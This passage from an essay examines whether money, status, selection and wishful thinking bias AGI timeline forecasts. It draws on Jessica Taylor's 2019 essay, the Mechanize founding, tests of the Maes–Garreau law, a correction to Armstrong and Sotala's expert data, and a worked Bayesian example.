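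### Money, status and secrecy

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor published an essay whose title called short timelines a scam. She began with an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. Her colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

Taylor's main argument was that the leader of an expensive project has to claim it is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is near. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By Taylor's account, the project got €1.3 billion from the European Union, though many people considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of rivals can also bring in money. When Japan launched a large AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat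 to get government funding, as their colleagues later admitted privately.

Taylor didn't think most of these people were consciously lying. She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them. She thought it had become a serious problem by the time 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years.

Scott Alexander objected that "scam" is the wrong word for honest but biased reasoning. He also said that most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Another reader answered that nonprofits and universities have their own incentive, because they sell guidance, and people want guidance about a technology with great opportunities and risks.

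Taylor also cited as evidence how AI researchers treat critics. After Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, his colleagues at MIT avoided eating lunch with him. In 2018, researchers told Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, that he should offer solutions or make his case at the field's own conferences. Taylor argued that if critics must offer their own plan for AGI, the public will hear only from people who have one.

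But two of the researchers Taylor quoted didn't believe in short timelines. Yann LeCun was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Zachary Lipton replied that Taylor had left out some context, and that he was more skeptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor added a note to the essay saying that such rules favor short timelines whatever the people enforcing them believe. She may be right about the effect, but in that case the exchange with Marcus isn't evidence of the researchers' motives.

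The executives' ten-year forecasts run until 2029, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet. Six years after the essay was published, one reader who had joined the original discussion wrote that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it.

Company heads have the most obvious financial interest. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was too early on most readings. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still gives some weight to the forecasts of AI company leaders, because they see the next models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It expects their predictions to be too early, but perhaps by only a few years. This correction is more useful than dismissing the forecasts,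 because it estimates the direction and rough size of the bias and can be checked against later events.

### Reasons to give a late date

Several of Taylor's readers thought the pressure favored late dates instead. Researchers who remembered the AI winters feared that the field would lose money and credibility when the hype collapsed, so a late date looked more scientific. One reader added that a person can say AGI is far away but narrow AI will be enormously useful, and so attract most of the funding without having to think about the dangers. A company that sells AI has a similar reason to describe it as ordinary software, since frightening customers and regulators would hurt its business.

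Kokotajlo's claim that people with early dates often kept quiet implies that the public hears too few early forecasts. He also said that everyone he considered reasonable gave dates within a certain range. The person he was arguing with worried that he was presenting his view as a consensus without evidence others could inspect. Kokotajlo answered that the same complaint applies to anyone who calls ten years "short", since they are assuming that longer is normal. They agreed to replace such loaded words with numbers, but a forecaster who judges people's reasonableness partly by their dates will still tend to find that reasonable people agree with him.

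If people who predict early dates stay quiet in public, private surveys should give earlier dates than public statements do. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares the two for seven older surveys. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than similar people had given in public. One gave a date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the public statements. A 1973 poll of AI experts also gave later dates than public predictions did, according to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*.

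This suggests that people with short timelines used to be more vocal. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who was describing a particular community some years later, but he offered no such comparison for that community.

### The forecasters who founded Mechanize

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to start Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the public backlash against Besiroglu for wanting to replace human workers. People who worry about AI risk were also angry because they had relied on research from Epoch, which had introduced itself as an organisation that would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI.

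One critic said the founders had damaged something everyone shared. Forecasting groups need staff with different opinions, and outsiders need to be able to talk to them freely, but both are harder if employees may later use what they learn to speed up AI. Another reader was less surprised, because Jaime Sevilla, who ran Epoch, supported faster AI development on balance and wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover. But Sevilla had said so openly only during the controversy, so earlier readers couldn't have taken his views into account.

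The new company, Mechanize, is weak evidence that its founders' earlier forecasts were biased. Erdil was known for long timelines, and his known mistakes came from expecting progress to be too slow, whereas a firm that sells automation would presumably like investors to think automation is close. A critic could reply that a long timeline makes it easier to see such a company as harmless. But if the same motive could explain either an early date or a late one, it gives readers no reason to adjust his dates either way.

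Anyone can check a published figure for computing power, but readers can't see why Epoch's staff chose to collect it, study particular questions or emphasise particular results. Those choices are a more reasonable concern than the figures themselves.

Some readers wanted organisations like Epoch to hire people who share their values. An opponent answered that if Epoch hired only people who believed in short timelines and high risk, its forecasts would repeat those views. Others replied that a person can expect AGI to come late, or have no idea when it will come, and still not want to speed it up. One of them thought the risk of extinction was low, but said that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would be very bad.

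Another suggestion was to hire people with any view on timelines but have them agree, possibly by contract, not to start companies that speed up AI. The opponent doubted such contracts would be legal or that anyone would sign them. He also thought a weak social norm wouldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, while a strong one would drive away the same independent thinkers that a test of beliefs would. Someone else asked whether the rule would also apply to people who left OpenAI over safety concerns. If they could use their knowledge only in ways OpenAI approved of, they could hardly warn anyone.

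A milder proposal was a waiting period like the temporary restrictions many officials face when they leave government, which guard against both actual and apparent impropriety. The reader who made the comparison wasn't convinced that the Mechanize founders had owed Epoch one. A waiting period seems the least harmful of these ideas, because it limits what people do without restricting their beliefs. But readers still wouldn't know whether a forecaster was already planning a company when she published her forecast unless she disclosed it.

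### Do people predict AI just in time for themselves?

Some accusations of bias can be tested. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to benefit them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the years when the predictors would turn 70. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept her data.

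Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year. For 55 predictions, they could also estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of those 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law.

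Their first attempt had used 37 predictions, one per person. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, reported that six of them (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Sotala posted most of the individual results in the discussion, so we can try a different window. Under the law, people expect the technology shortly *before* they die, so we can check the last ten years of life and the year of death. Nine of the 37 dates fall in that window, compared with three in the eleven years before it and six in the eleven years after. That gives the law slight support, but choosing the window after seeing the numbers makes it easy to find a pattern.

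AI Impacts tested the law without using a window, by measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would expect to wait 50 years and a 70-year-old ten, and the correlation would be −1. In the data it was −0.017, or practically zero. One reader of *2025 in AI predictions* had the impression that older researchers now give later dates, which would be the opposite of what the law predicts.

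Maes may still have been right about uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI could. AI Impacts suggests also testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for Kokotajlo's early dates, since he expects AI to be dangerous. That expectation doesn't rule out other motives, such as wanting his work to be urgent.

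### The experts who weren't a group

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts had made very similar predictions, came from a mistake. They reported that 34% of 62 experts and 39% of 33 non-experts had put AI 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, so an expert who gave arguments could count as a non-expert, and a non-expert who cited experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others were in both groups.

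Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The 2026 RAND review still repeats the claim that experts and non-experts can't be told apart.

The groups looked different when AI Impacts sorted the predictors by their actual work. The table combines medians from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* with percentages Armstrong calculated for Grace's correction.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
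|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians come from only 41 predictions, including six from futurists and six from "others", so the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers is the most reliable difference.

### Bias without dishonesty

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for why AGI researchers expect AI sooner than others do. They might be too optimistic about their own projects, they might know more, or people who already expected AGI soon might be more likely to work on it. She found that all three would produce similar curves, so the data couldn't distinguish between them.

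Selection can have a large effect even if everyone is honest and equally well informed. Suppose ten people expect AGI in 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 years. Their median is 35 years. If the five with the shortest timelines become AGI researchers, the median in the field is 20 years. If only the two most excited researchers write about it in public, readers see only the estimates of 10 and 15 years.

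AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection bias could be as large as the gaps between the groups' forecasts, which is about two decades for AGI researchers and other AI researchers. This is an upper limit because some of the gap may come from real knowledge.

In the newest comparison, the forecasts of LEAP's industry group didn't stand out from those of its other experts. This gives little support to the idea that self-interest inflates industry workers' forecasts by much. The Forecasting Research Institute said the result raised questions about the popular idea that economists are sceptics and AI companies' employees are enthusiasts. However, most of the industry group worked outside the leading companies, so the comparison is a weak test of bias among those companies' own staff.

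Selection could also help explain why the heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does, since people who think AGI is decades away have less reason to start a company to build it.

Short-term forecasts can also be checked for bias. Epoch AI found that in the survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. They were not clearly less accurate than the others, as they should have been if enthusiasm had badly distorted their judgement. This is evidence against a large bias in their forecasts for the next year, but they could still be biased about AGI.

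### How much to discount an interested forecaster

A prediction is weaker evidence when the person making it has something to gain from it. Suppose a reader gives AGI within five years a 20% chance, and a company head then announces that he expects it. The reader thinks he would say this 90% of the time if AGI were that close and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the prediction helps him raise money. His announcement is 1.5 times as likely if AGI is close, so her estimate should rise to 27%. If she instead heard the prediction from someone with nothing to gain, who would make it 90% of the time if AGI were that close but only 10% of the time if it weren't, her estimate should rise to 69%.

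With these numbers, the motive removes most of the statement's value as evidence, but the reader has no reason to lower her estimate. She should lower it only if he were more likely to predict AGI soon when it wasn't close than when it was.

The discount applies to his word, not to evidence she can check. Titotal found problems in the *AI 2027* forecasters' equations without needing to know what they stood to gain from an early date. Motives matter much more when forecasters keep their reasons private, as in Taylor's first example. One of her readers suggested that such forecasters could still publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning comes from private arguments and how much from base rates. Another pointed out that two people who don't trust each other may both trust a third, who can look at the evidence for them.

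METR had roughly that role in its November 2026 report on Anthropic's research, most of which outsiders can't check. A reader who trusts METR doesn't have to rely only on Anthropic's honesty to believe the report, but should still ask what METR's staff saw and who chose what to show them.
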